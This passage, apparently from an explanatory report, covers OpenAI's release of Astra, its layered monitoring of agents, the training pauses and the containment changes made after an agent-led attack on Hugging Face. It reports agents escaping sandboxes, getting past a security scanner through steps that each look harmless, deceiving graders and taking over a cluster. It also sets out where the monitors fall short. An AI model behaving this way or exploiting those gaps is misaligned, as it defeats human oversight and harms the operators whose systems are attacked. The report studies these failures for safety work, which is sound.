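OpenAI tested the models alone, without the filters that normally surround them, and used prompts that other AI models had written specifically to get past GPT models. The figure therefore doesn't show how often dangerous requests succeed in OpenAI's products. The comparison is also somewhat biased in Astra's favour, because OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise one style of attack, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in training.

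Tests of the whole system had better results. Jailbreaks that had worked on earlier models produced no successful attacks on ExploitBench. Four private companies hired to look for new jailbreaks found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, even though they could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help build attacks, and the company says it has added protections against them. It expects there will always be some jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request.

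### The dispute over releasing a Critical model

Astra went on general release 27 days after OpenAI first said it might be Critical. OpenAI does not consider the release rushed. A spokesperson told reporters on 1 September that Astra was already some weeks late because of extra safety work and the pause after the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI makes two arguments for the release. The first is that defenders need these abilities before attackers get them. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's policy proposal of 21 October, calls the present a "defender's window". OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and operators of critical infrastructure. Its second argument is that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, as the framework requires.

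The argument about defenders supports giving Astra to defenders, but it is a much weaker reason for a general release, because ordinary users cannot use most of the abilities in question. OpenAI could have offered Astra only through Daybreak. The case for releasing it to everyone therefore depends almost entirely on the safeguards.

OpenAI has published only a summary of the evidence for that. It keeps the full Safeguards Report internal, partly because the report could help attackers. The summary covers both people misusing Astra and Astra acting without permission. On the second danger, OpenAI reports that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

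Critics object that OpenAI writes the rule, judges whether it has met the rule and can change it. The most detailed criticism dates from April 2025, when the second version of the Preparedness Framework came out and OpenAI had no Critical model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, called the new version clearly better but said it "isn't much of a commitment", because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. This objection fits Astra well, because "sufficiently minimize" has no number attached and OpenAI had not published a Critical standard against which anyone could check the release.

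In the same month, the AI critic Gary Marcus told Fortune that OpenAI was signalling that nothing it says about safety is "carved in stone". He was objecting to a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. To use the clause, OpenAI must announce the change, show that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. OpenAI did not invoke it in its September posts on Astra, so the release does not bear out Marcus's fear. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, said more broadly that voluntary commitments "only go so far".

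The decision-making rules give the critics some support. OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can make decisions without it. The board can reverse those decisions, but the framework does not require anyone outside the company to approve a release. It is also unclear who was doing the detailed work that summer. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

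The fact that OpenAI was judging its own model seems to have been less of a problem for the rating than for the release. OpenAI gave Astra the stricter rating even though the evidence left some room for a lower one, and outsiders can partly check the rating by testing the model. They have much less evidence with which to check OpenAI's claim that its safeguards are sufficient.

### The revision that had not arrived

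In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It released Astra without having published that update.

OpenAI said on 18 August that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment, and that it intended to involve outside organizations. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* described this as a rewrite in progress.

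Six weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, the kind of detailed, evidence-based argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices" and offered initial guidelines in the meantime.

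OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards from training to release, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December. The framework's largest gap is that it does not state what a Critical standard requires, which a revision could fix. Until then, OpenAI can meet the duty to halt development with a standard it has not published.

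## How does the new monitoring work?

OpenAI's new monitoring works in stages. Small detectors check every token (word fragment) that a model writes. When something looks suspicious, AI models examine the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI sends the most serious cases to staff and expects them to pause the activity unless they can quickly show that the alarm is false. Before the summer, the company had two narrower systems, one for its programming agents and one for a single long-running model.

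### Monitoring of programming agents, March 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitored the coding agents its employees used. An AI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time, read the full record of each conversation, including what the agent had seen, what it had done and how it had reasoned. OpenAI said this covered 99.9% of its internal programming traffic and that the more serious cases went to people for review within 30 minutes.

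By then the system had been running for five months and had checked tens of millions of records, according to IT Brief UK, a technology news site. No real conversation triggered the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserved for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, many of them because staff were testing the system. That is about seven a day, few enough for people to read.

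The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported, plus some they had not. This is a fairly easy test, because employees report only what they notice.

Most of the misbehaviour OpenAI found looked like overeagerness to finish a task. Some agents disguised their commands, used other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, or tried to upload files to the public internet. The agents in the July hacking tests did similar things on a much larger scale, but this monitoring system did not cover those tests.

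### A monitor for a long-running model, July 2026

In a post on 20 July, OpenAI described closer oversight of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier in the year, the same model had disproved a mathematical conjecture from 1946. In the post, OpenAI does not connect the model with the attack on Hugging Face.

During limited use inside the company, the model kept trying where earlier models had given up. In one test, it had to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but the public benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, taking about an hour to find a way out of its sandbox and then publishing its method.

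OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and six later record-setting entries cited it, which an alert after the upload could not have undone.

In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted for the same problem. After a security scanner blocked its first attempt, the model deliberately got past the scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable on their own. OpenAI concluded that it had to judge the aim of a whole sequence of actions, as well as whether each action was allowed.

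OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the model's full sequence of reasoning and actions in a task. If the model seems to be bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if it was a false alarm.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and running the model again. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, though OpenAI gives no figures. The comparison was inexact because the model did not always repeat its original behavior.

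OpenAI rated everything the safeguards missed as low severity. In one of these cases, the model explored other computers without good reason and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. That incident may have done no harm, but the July attack also grew out of agents exploring systems unrelated to their tasks.

OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks. It had deliberately made the first version cautious and was still trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

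One weakness of this design is that the person reviewing an alarm is usually the one who wants the task finished. The system OpenAI introduced in August sends its most serious alerts to the safety, security and research teams.

### Detectors that run at every token

The system OpenAI described on 18 August begins with activation classifiers. A language model writes one token at a time, and it calculates large sets of numbers, called activations, to choose each one. An activation classifier is a small detector that uses some of these numbers to estimate whether the model is doing something its developers want to know about, such as preparing to copy private data.

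Developers usually train such a classifier on examples they have labelled harmful or harmless. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and raises a flag if the total passes a threshold. OpenAI did not say in August which kind it uses.

The main advantage of using a classifier is its lower cost. The model has to calculate its activations anyway, so a classifier that reads them adds very little computation. Having a second model of similar size read everything could roughly double the computing bill.

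OpenAI runs the classifiers "at every sampled token". "Sampled" here means generated, so the classifiers check everything the model writes, including its reasoning, the commands it gives to its tools, and its final answer.

According to its post of 1 September, OpenAI had already added activation classifiers to GPT-5.6's safeguards to detect customers who wanted help with harmful hacking. The August system uses them to detect an agent that misbehaves without anyone asking it to.

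### Automated investigators

A flag from a classifier goes through a series of automated investigators before it can reach staff. The investigators use more computing power at each step, and they examine the agent's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity.

In its description of 29 October, OpenAI divides the automated part into four layers, numbered from 0 to 3:

- Layer 0: activation probes, another name for the classifiers
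- Layer 1: a model-based reviewer
- Layer 2: an investigative agent
- Layer 3: an automated investigation

People respond after that. The names suggest that the later layers can do more than read a record once. An investigative agent could follow up a suspicion in several steps, for example by checking what a command changed.

The full sequence of actions matters most in hacking tests. An agent that finds a password inside the program it has to attack may be doing its task, but if it then uses a password to log in to one of OpenAI's own servers, it has gone outside its task.

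### What the monitors look for

In the post of 18 August, OpenAI names four things that the investigators look for: unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives a longer list of warning signs:

- deception
- cheating and reward hacking
- copying data out of a system without permission
- getting around security controls or other safeguards
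- sabotage
- destructive behaviour

These vary greatly in urgency. Models take forbidden shortcuts in training all the time, and OpenAI could not page its security staff about each one. It reserves its highest-priority alert for a likely violation of "a critical security boundary", a term it does not define in the post. Presumably this would include breaking out of a sandbox but not looking up an answer on a public website.

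Neither list mentions unauthorised communication between agents, although the message board was among the first warning signs OpenAI staff noticed in May. Both lists give examples and may be incomplete, and OpenAI does include unauthorised coordination in its plans for responding to incidents. But a message board can grow for weeks without any agent stealing or destroying anything. Monitors that looked only for the listed behaviour might not raise the alarm until agents started using the board to break into something.

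OpenAI is also adding security monitoring that does not depend on reading a model's reasoning. It plans to use the same basic monitoring of accounts and networks across all its research systems, with extra sensors on individual computers to detect, for example, a program gaining rights it should not have. It is setting up decoys that trigger an alert when someone accesses them. A conventional security tool raised the alarm on 27 June, so this kind of monitoring can detect agents too.

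### An invented example: ten dangerous runs in a million

Dangerous behaviour is rare in the activity OpenAI has to check, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose agents complete a million runs, ten of which are dangerous. The first stage flags all ten, but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs. The second stage checks every flagged run and passes on all ten dangerous ones, along with 0.1% of the harmless ones.

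| Point in the process | Harmless runs | Dangerous runs | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 999,990 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| After the first stage | About 10,000 | 10 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| After the second stage | About 10 | 10 | About 1 in 2 |

With only the first stage, staff would receive about 10,010 alerts. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours. With both stages, staff would receive about 20 alerts, which would take a little over three hours to check.

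OpenAI could instead run the more accurate second stage on all million runs. If the error rate stayed at 0.1%, that would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Combining the stages produces fewer false alarms and costs much less, because the expensive investigators read about 10,000 runs instead of a million.

The example is optimistic because it assumes that the second stage keeps its 0.1% error rate on flagged runs. The harmless runs that get flagged are the ones that look most suspicious, so the error rate on them could be higher. If the second stage wrongly passed on 1% of them, staff would have about 100 false alarms to check alongside the ten real ones.

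It also assumes that neither stage misses anything. If each stage caught 90% of the dangerous runs that reached it, only about eight of the ten would reach staff. A run that the first stage fails to flag never reaches the later stages, so it makes sense to set the first stage to flag too many runs and let the investigators remove the false alarms.

### The two 30-minute periods

OpenAI set two time limits of 30 minutes in August, which are easy to mistake for one:

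- **Alert:** OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity.
- **Decision:** For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Both periods start after the agent has begun to misbehave. Suppose an agent starts breaking out of its sandbox at 12:00 and the monitors flag it at 12:20. The alert could go out at 12:50, and the staff could pause the run at 13:20. OpenAI would have met both limits, but the agent would have kept running for 80 minutes after it started breaking out.

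That may be long enough to do damage. When one of Anthropic's models published a malicious software package this year, 15 real systems installed it within about an hour.

The delay before the first period starts could be short, because the classifiers run while the model is writing. But the August wording does not make clear whether the monitors have "surfaced" something when a classifier first flags it or only when the investigators have finished, which would add the investigators' time to the 30 minutes.

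News reports could make the system sound faster than this. Bloomberg's *OpenAI makes AI safety changes in wake of Hugging Face breach* described the goal as "alerting safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes", without saying when the 30 minutes begin.

The limits also depended on people, since the first was a goal and the second was an instruction to staff. OpenAI wrote on 26 August that it was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it had paged did not respond "within a short period of time". It did not mention doing this for training runs.

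Even so, the second limit is a large improvement on July, when staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the final alert. OpenAI says the system would have caught the July attack more than a day before the breach, which would have left ample time for both periods.

### Which activity the monitors cover

OpenAI widened the monitoring in several steps. The table lists what the company said it monitored, or required staff to monitor, at each step.

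| Date | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Before the July attack | Mainly employees' use of the most advanced models, especially for programming, and the most advanced reinforcement learning runs; not all training and inference with tools |
| 7 August | All uses of Astra as an agent, including training and evaluation |
| 18 August | All reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol; all other inference with tools for Astra |
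| 3 September, Astra's release | Full trajectories, including chains of thought, for Astra and similar models inside OpenAI; all customers' use of Astra with tools |
| 29 October | All reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as Astra; safeguards for customers' use of Astra |

OpenAI's descriptions of its monitoring before July do not quite match. The 18 August post says the monitoring included the most advanced training runs, while the technical report says it focused on programming "rather than research workloads", which would normally include training.

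It is also unclear how quickly OpenAI closed the gaps. On 26 August, it was still "ramping up deployment" of the monitors, aiming to cover every workload in which a model has access to tools. The rule announced on 18 August had already made monitoring compulsory for much of that work. OpenAI may have started with the most capable models and still been extending the system to the rest.

OpenAI's August rule applied to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, the company described full coverage for models at least as capable as Astra, which is a higher bar. OpenAI may not have dropped the earlier rule, but a rule that started at Astra's level would leave out GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack.

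### What customers notice

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it extended the monitoring to all customer tasks in which the model uses tools. The system is similar to the internal one and uses classifiers to check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour.

For customers, the monitoring can stop an activity automatically. In ChatGPT or Codex, it may pause Astra's task until the user reviews the action. Elsewhere, such as when another company's software calls the model directly, the task stops instead of pausing.

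Asking the user makes sense when the danger is that Astra exceeds its instructions, because the user knows what those instructions were. It would be useless against a user who wants Astra to attack someone. OpenAI relies on Astra's refusals and separate filters to guard against such users.

In its 1 September post, OpenAI warned that its safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. This could happen to tasks that seem unrelated to hacking, or to long-running agents. The company said it would keep adjusting the system, and that it wants future models to behave well enough never to trigger it.

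Codex also has an optional safeguard called auto-review, which acts earlier. Before an agent takes a step that needs special permission, a second model reviews it and either blocks it or asks the user to confirm. In early experiments on records from the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

### The cost of monitoring

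On 18 August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its agents takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the agents use to write their reasoning, commands and answers. The figure varies substantially between different kinds of training and evaluation.

The 20% is relative to the computing power OpenAI uses for inference. The company also uses a great deal of computing power to adjust its models' weights during training, so monitoring adds less than 20% to the total used in a typical training run.

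Most of the overhead probably comes from the investigators, since the classifiers use so little computing power. The overhead is then roughly the share of activity that the investigators examine, multiplied by how much computing power they use relative to the agents. It would be 20% if they examined a fifth of all activity with as much computing power as the agents had used on it, or 1% of all activity with 20 times as much. OpenAI did not publish the share or the relative computing power in August.

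This also explains why the cost varies. Agents in a hacking test constantly do things that look suspicious, so the classifiers are likely to send more of their activity to the investigators than that of agents editing spreadsheets. OpenAI could save money by making the classifiers less sensitive, but they would then miss more misbehavior.

OpenAI says only that monitoring customers' use of Astra has a "significant compute cost". This is still a substantial commitment, because the company pays for monitoring on every task that uses tools, and nearly all of those tasks are presumably harmless. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, told reporters on 18 August that the new safeguards as a whole were "by no means sufficient", given how fast models were improving, according to Bloomberg.

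### Using the monitors to measure behaviour

OpenAI also uses monitoring to judge whether its models' behaviour is improving. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, lists monitoring as one of three methods, alongside fixed tests and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring can reveal problems that nobody thought to write a test for, as it did with the long-running model.

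Before Astra's release, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests Astra behaves better, but OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to write incriminating information in its chain of thought, which could explain some of the drop.

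## What did OpenAI pause, and what did it change before restarting?

OpenAI paused four kinds of work in July and August 2026, each for a different length of time. The longest pause with a known end date was on the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run, and it ended on 28 August. OpenAI continued its work on customer products, as well as smaller training runs and tests.

### The four pauses

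| Work that stopped | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs in research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Around 20 July, right after OpenAI discovered its role in the attack | Case by case, no final date given |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | After the attack, no exact date given | After two weeks, by 18 August |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | 7 August | Case by case, with many workloads still on hold on 18 August |
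| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | No date given | 28 August |

OpenAI's first and most abrupt pause came on 20 July. According to its technical report, the company blocked ExploitGym from running and required new sandboxes for its research agents, at first with no outbound network access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload separately. Axios reported that in early August, OpenAI staff at the Black Hat conference said the company was still slowing its testing while it upgraded security.

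This pause probably overlapped with the two-week training pause. Reinforcement learning requires inference because the model learns by attempting tasks, so stopping runs with code or internet tools would have stopped much of the training too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on 30 July that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the breach forced the company to pause its model training. If he meant the two-week pause, it began between 20 and 30 July and ended between 3 and 13 August.

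The Astra pause began later and had a different cause, the early August test results. OpenAI moved Astra workloads one by one to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work. It has not said when the last one resumed, but it must have restarted enough of them to finish testing the model before the 3 September release.

On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it had restarted its largest run, "the large frontier RL run" for a future version of Astra, four days earlier. In August it had called this run "planned", so it is unclear whether the run had already begun when OpenAI put it on hold. If the hold began no earlier than 20 July, it lasted at most 39 days. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when it announced the restart.

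OpenAI did not plan to bring back the internal research model that drove the attack. Staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work with the model's family, but they later found another saved copy still in light use and shut it down on 29 July.

### Stronger containment

OpenAI's old sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could reach other computers that did. OpenAI designed the new ones on the assumption that agents will sometimes break through one part, including by finding flaws nobody knew about.

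OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for code written by a model. The agents in July worked in containers, which share the core of the host machine's operating system. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the machine that hosted their container. The new sandboxes are virtual machines, which have their own operating systems and are harder to break out of. The requirement also covers software that only processes a model's output, since a malicious file can take over the program that opens it.

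These sandboxes now have two separate layers of network controls, one on the sandbox and one on the cluster it runs on, so an agent that breaks out of its sandbox should still be unable to reach the internet. In July, a flaw in the package server was enough to let agents get online.

Suppose, for illustration, that each layer stops 99 of every 100 escape attempts. If the layers fail independently, only about one attempt in 10,000 gets through both. But OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in July, so a few could still escape and tell the others how. The layers could also share a weakness, which would make them more likely to fail together.

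OpenAI also wants to stop agents from changing the network controls, as they did during the takeover of its cluster in July. Independent firewalls now enforce the limits, and further controls are meant to keep a compromised system from opening new connections.

OpenAI has removed the package server from the research sandboxes and is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that agents can reach. It is also reducing accounts' permanent access rights, because many sandboxes had shared one login to the package server.

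OpenAI still allows some internet access. High-risk work can use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages, and other research can use it to fetch live pages if OpenAI approves the case. This appears to be the service through which agents misused Hugging Face accounts in May. Keeping it is justifiable because some research needs the web, but its safety depends on how strict staff are about granting exceptions.

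OpenAI has moved the research model's saved versions to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and begun changing their encryption keys. It is also tightening access to the weights of other models. OpenAI has not reported that its agents stole any weights, but the agents that took over the cluster read stored passwords and keys, and a later group with similar access might reach a model's weights. OpenAI could not undo such a theft by switching off its own computers.

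OpenAI is also building tools that use its own models to regularly attack its research systems. These attacks could reveal flaws like the second one in the package server, which agents found less than two days after staff closed the first. OpenAI needs to repeat the attacks because a routine change to one system can open a gap in another.

Zvi Mowshowitz, writing in August, approved of the stronger security but worried that OpenAI too readily expected AI models to do most of the security work. A model that tests the defences may miss what a more capable one would find. In OpenAI's tests before release, Astra broke through one of three programs that control internet access, which gives some reason for concern.

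Much of this work was unfinished when OpenAI described it on 26 August. The technical report lists the measures as "changes made", but uses "is developing" or "is restricting" for several of them. OpenAI restarted its largest run two days later. It says the new safety and security requirements were in place by then, which could be true of the systems used for that run even if other systems were not ready. But the post announcing the restart does not list the requirements or name anyone outside the company who checked them.

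### Changes to training

OpenAI is also changing its training, because better containment limits what an agent can reach but does not make the agent less likely to try to exceed those limits. Part of the change is applying its existing methods to more of the training process.

Earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking into systems outside their task. As one change, OpenAI is adding reward models (AI models that score an agent's attempts) to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour across its reinforcement learning tasks. An agent that reaches the right answer by breaking in should then score worse than one that stays within its limits.

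Models could also try to defeat these reward models, just as the agents in July tried to defeat the stricter check they expected. OpenAI says it is also training models not to exploit weaknesses in graders or human oversight.

OpenAI has also begun to reward agents for stopping safely or reporting that a task is broken. Anthropic's experiment, which let models leave a broken task without penalty, suggests that this can help. But rewarding models for stopping could also teach them to give up on tasks that are merely hard. OpenAI still wants persistent models, and an agent may need hours of work to tell a hard task from an impossible one.

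Another change is training meant to help OpenAI's models resist manipulation through channels where they cannot verify the sender. A model with this training should recognise that another agent's "GO" on a message board does not authorise an attack. It can still work with other agents through the tool OpenAI provides for this.

OpenAI is also setting severity thresholds for misbehaviour during a training run. It would contain the most serious behaviour immediately, correct less serious behaviour while training continues, and leave some problems to be fixed before the next run. The thresholds address one of the clearest failures of the spring, when misbehaviour increased during training and OpenAI measured the trend only afterwards. OpenAI does not give the thresholds in its report, so outsiders cannot tell how much misbehaviour would stop a run.

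OpenAI is changing the text used in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a very large collection of text before reinforcement learning begins. It is adding material on the dangers of unauthorised access and destructive actions, and filtering out AI-written text that could teach bad behaviour. It also plans to run alignment tests on models it never intends to release, like the one that led the July attack, and on models whose output it uses to train others.

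### How Astra behaved in the new tests

OpenAI has published two results that suggest its alignment work is having an effect. It added "honeypots" to the hardest ExploitGym tasks. These are bait systems that an agent could attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, tried to reach the honeypots in 56% of tests. Astra never tried to, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

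In the other test, a second model blocked an action that an agent tried to take during office work. The agent could then stop, find a safer method, try a similar command or exploit a badly configured system to avoid the review. OpenAI counted the last two as failures. Astra never tried to get around the review.

The difference in the honeypot test is large enough that it probably reflects a real improvement, but a score of zero does not mean that the behaviour is gone. OpenAI's post does not give the number of tests. If OpenAI ran 100, for example, a true rate of up to about 3% could still produce no attempts. At a rate of 3%, 600 out of 20,000 agents would make an attempt.

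OpenAI also built the honeypot test after studying the July attack, so the result is better evidence about that kind of behaviour than about new kinds. The company credits Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, including changes to pretraining and more careful grading, so the measures introduced after the attack may account for only part of the improvement.

### Altman's remark about misalignment

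In its August posts, OpenAI attributed the pauses mainly to the attack, Astra's hacking ability and the need for stronger safeguards. Altman was more direct in an interview for the TIME article *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). According to Heath's summary, as quoted by Mowshowitz, he said OpenAI was slowing its training because its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Altman added, "I think it is a good time to slow down."

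The remark suggests that the problem went beyond the research model that attacked Hugging Face. How far is unclear, because misalignment covers everything from a forbidden shortcut in a programming task to an attack on another company. Mowshowitz suggested that other models might have developed the problem on their own, or that OpenAI might have kept using models that had picked up habits from the message board. OpenAI has not said which is right.

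Two weeks later, OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date". This may be consistent with Altman's remark, since Astra could behave better than earlier models and still misbehave sometimes. He may also have been thinking of other models, including the one whose training was paused.

### Did the pauses slow OpenAI down?

OpenAI says the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not given a dollar figure. Altman told TIME that the company had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and to monitoring, which has an overhead of roughly 20%. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the new safeguards and the lost research time.

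The pauses had little visible effect on OpenAI's next release, Astra, which came out a few weeks late according to the company. Altman wrote in August that OpenAI still expected to release "great new models soon" and that the slowdown would affect later models. That is plausible, because the longest hold applied to a future version of Astra. But outsiders do not know OpenAI's original schedule, so they cannot check how long those models will be delayed.

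Joshua Saxe, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that OpenAI paused out of self-interest, since no company wants to train models that keep breaking out of their containers and creating legal risks. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had little choice, but credited it for taking an expensive step. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* called the hold on the largest run the clearest sign of how seriously OpenAI took the change. The hold ended ten days after OpenAI announced it.

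The self-interest argument fits the first pause best, because OpenAI could hardly have kept running agents in systems the agents had just taken over. It had more choice about the largest run, which it held back while it gathered evidence about alignment from smaller runs. That delay was short, but it is better evidence that OpenAI will accept delays for safety.

Altman continued to defend a slower pace in September. He acknowledged that the shift towards safety would have downsides but said it would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

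### Anthropic's six-week delay

In August, Anthropic suggested that it did not need a pause like OpenAI's, saying that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In November, the company delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he gives two main reasons, to improve the security of the model's weights and to improve its alignment. He says no incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he is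 not satisfied with progress by January.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that comes after pretraining, while Anthropic delayed the start of training for a new model. OpenAI was responding partly to an attack by its own agents, while Anthropic describes its delay as a precaution. Neither company stopped all its research.

For that reason, forecasters expect Anthropic's six-week delay to have little effect. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Researchers can keep improving their methods with existing models during the six weeks, so they don't lose most of that time. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher than the estimate.

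Anthropic is also trying a different measure, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help with research on more capable AI. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

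| Measure | Source of the estimate | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
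| 60-day wait for each new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |

In these estimates, a 14-day wait has more effect than a single six-week delay because it is repeated for every new AI model. All the figures depend on the same uncertain model of how AI speeds up its own development, so the two groups' similar results don't independently confirm each other.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a company can lose a good part of its lead even if the delay barely changes when dangerous AI arrives.

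Nobody has published a similar estimate for OpenAI's pauses. Its training pause was shorter than Anthropic's delay, and research continued during it too, so it may also have delayed dangerous capabilities by a matter of days. The initial stop to runs with code and internet tools could have slowed progress more per day, since it interrupted experiments as well as training.

A short delay can still be useful if the company uses the time to fix something, as OpenAI did.

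## How far can reading a model's reasoning be relied on?

Reading a model's reasoning is one of the best ways to catch a misbehaving agent, but OpenAI reported when it released Astra that this method works less well on the new model than it did on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors also check agents' actions, which helps a great deal against break-ins but very little against an agent that deliberately does poor work.

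### Why the reasoning is informative

A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token it writes. Hard problems need more, so the model writes down intermediate results and uses them as it continues, much as a person multiplies long numbers on paper. So if planning an attack on a server takes twenty steps, some of the plan will probably appear in the written reasoning.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper endorsed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, called reading a model's reasoning a unique opportunity for safety. It also warned that this opportunity might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions could affect it. Later that year, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced tests of monitorability, meaning how well a model's reasoning and actions reveal what it is doing. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability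 Evaluations* (2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test data.

The reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face was easy to interpret. OpenAI describes the agents as "highly explicit" about deceiving the test's scorer. One agent wrote that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked token, "potentially outside intended scope", but continued in order to get the solution.

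But those agents were rarely trying to hide anything from people. Their openness is good evidence that monitors can catch agents like them, but much weaker evidence about whether monitors can catch agents that try to hide what they're doing.

### What could spoil it

The best-known danger is training that penalises incriminating thoughts. If an agent writes that it will copy the answer and training lowers its score for that sentence, the agent can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing the sentence. The training rewards both equally. In experiments published in 2025, such training made agents behave better at first, but stronger pressure led them to keep cheating without mentioning it in their reasoning.

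A developer that penalises whatever its monitors flag may end up with a model that the monitors no longer flag. OpenAI devotes a section of its October post on monitoring to avoiding this problem.

Models could also learn to control their written reasoning, even if nobody penalises what it contains. OpenAI tested its reasoning models in March 2026 and found that they struggled to do this, but six months later Astra did not.

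A model might also become capable enough to do the work without writing out any steps. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning would then have nothing to read, whether or not the model was trying to hide anything.

### Reasoning graded by accident

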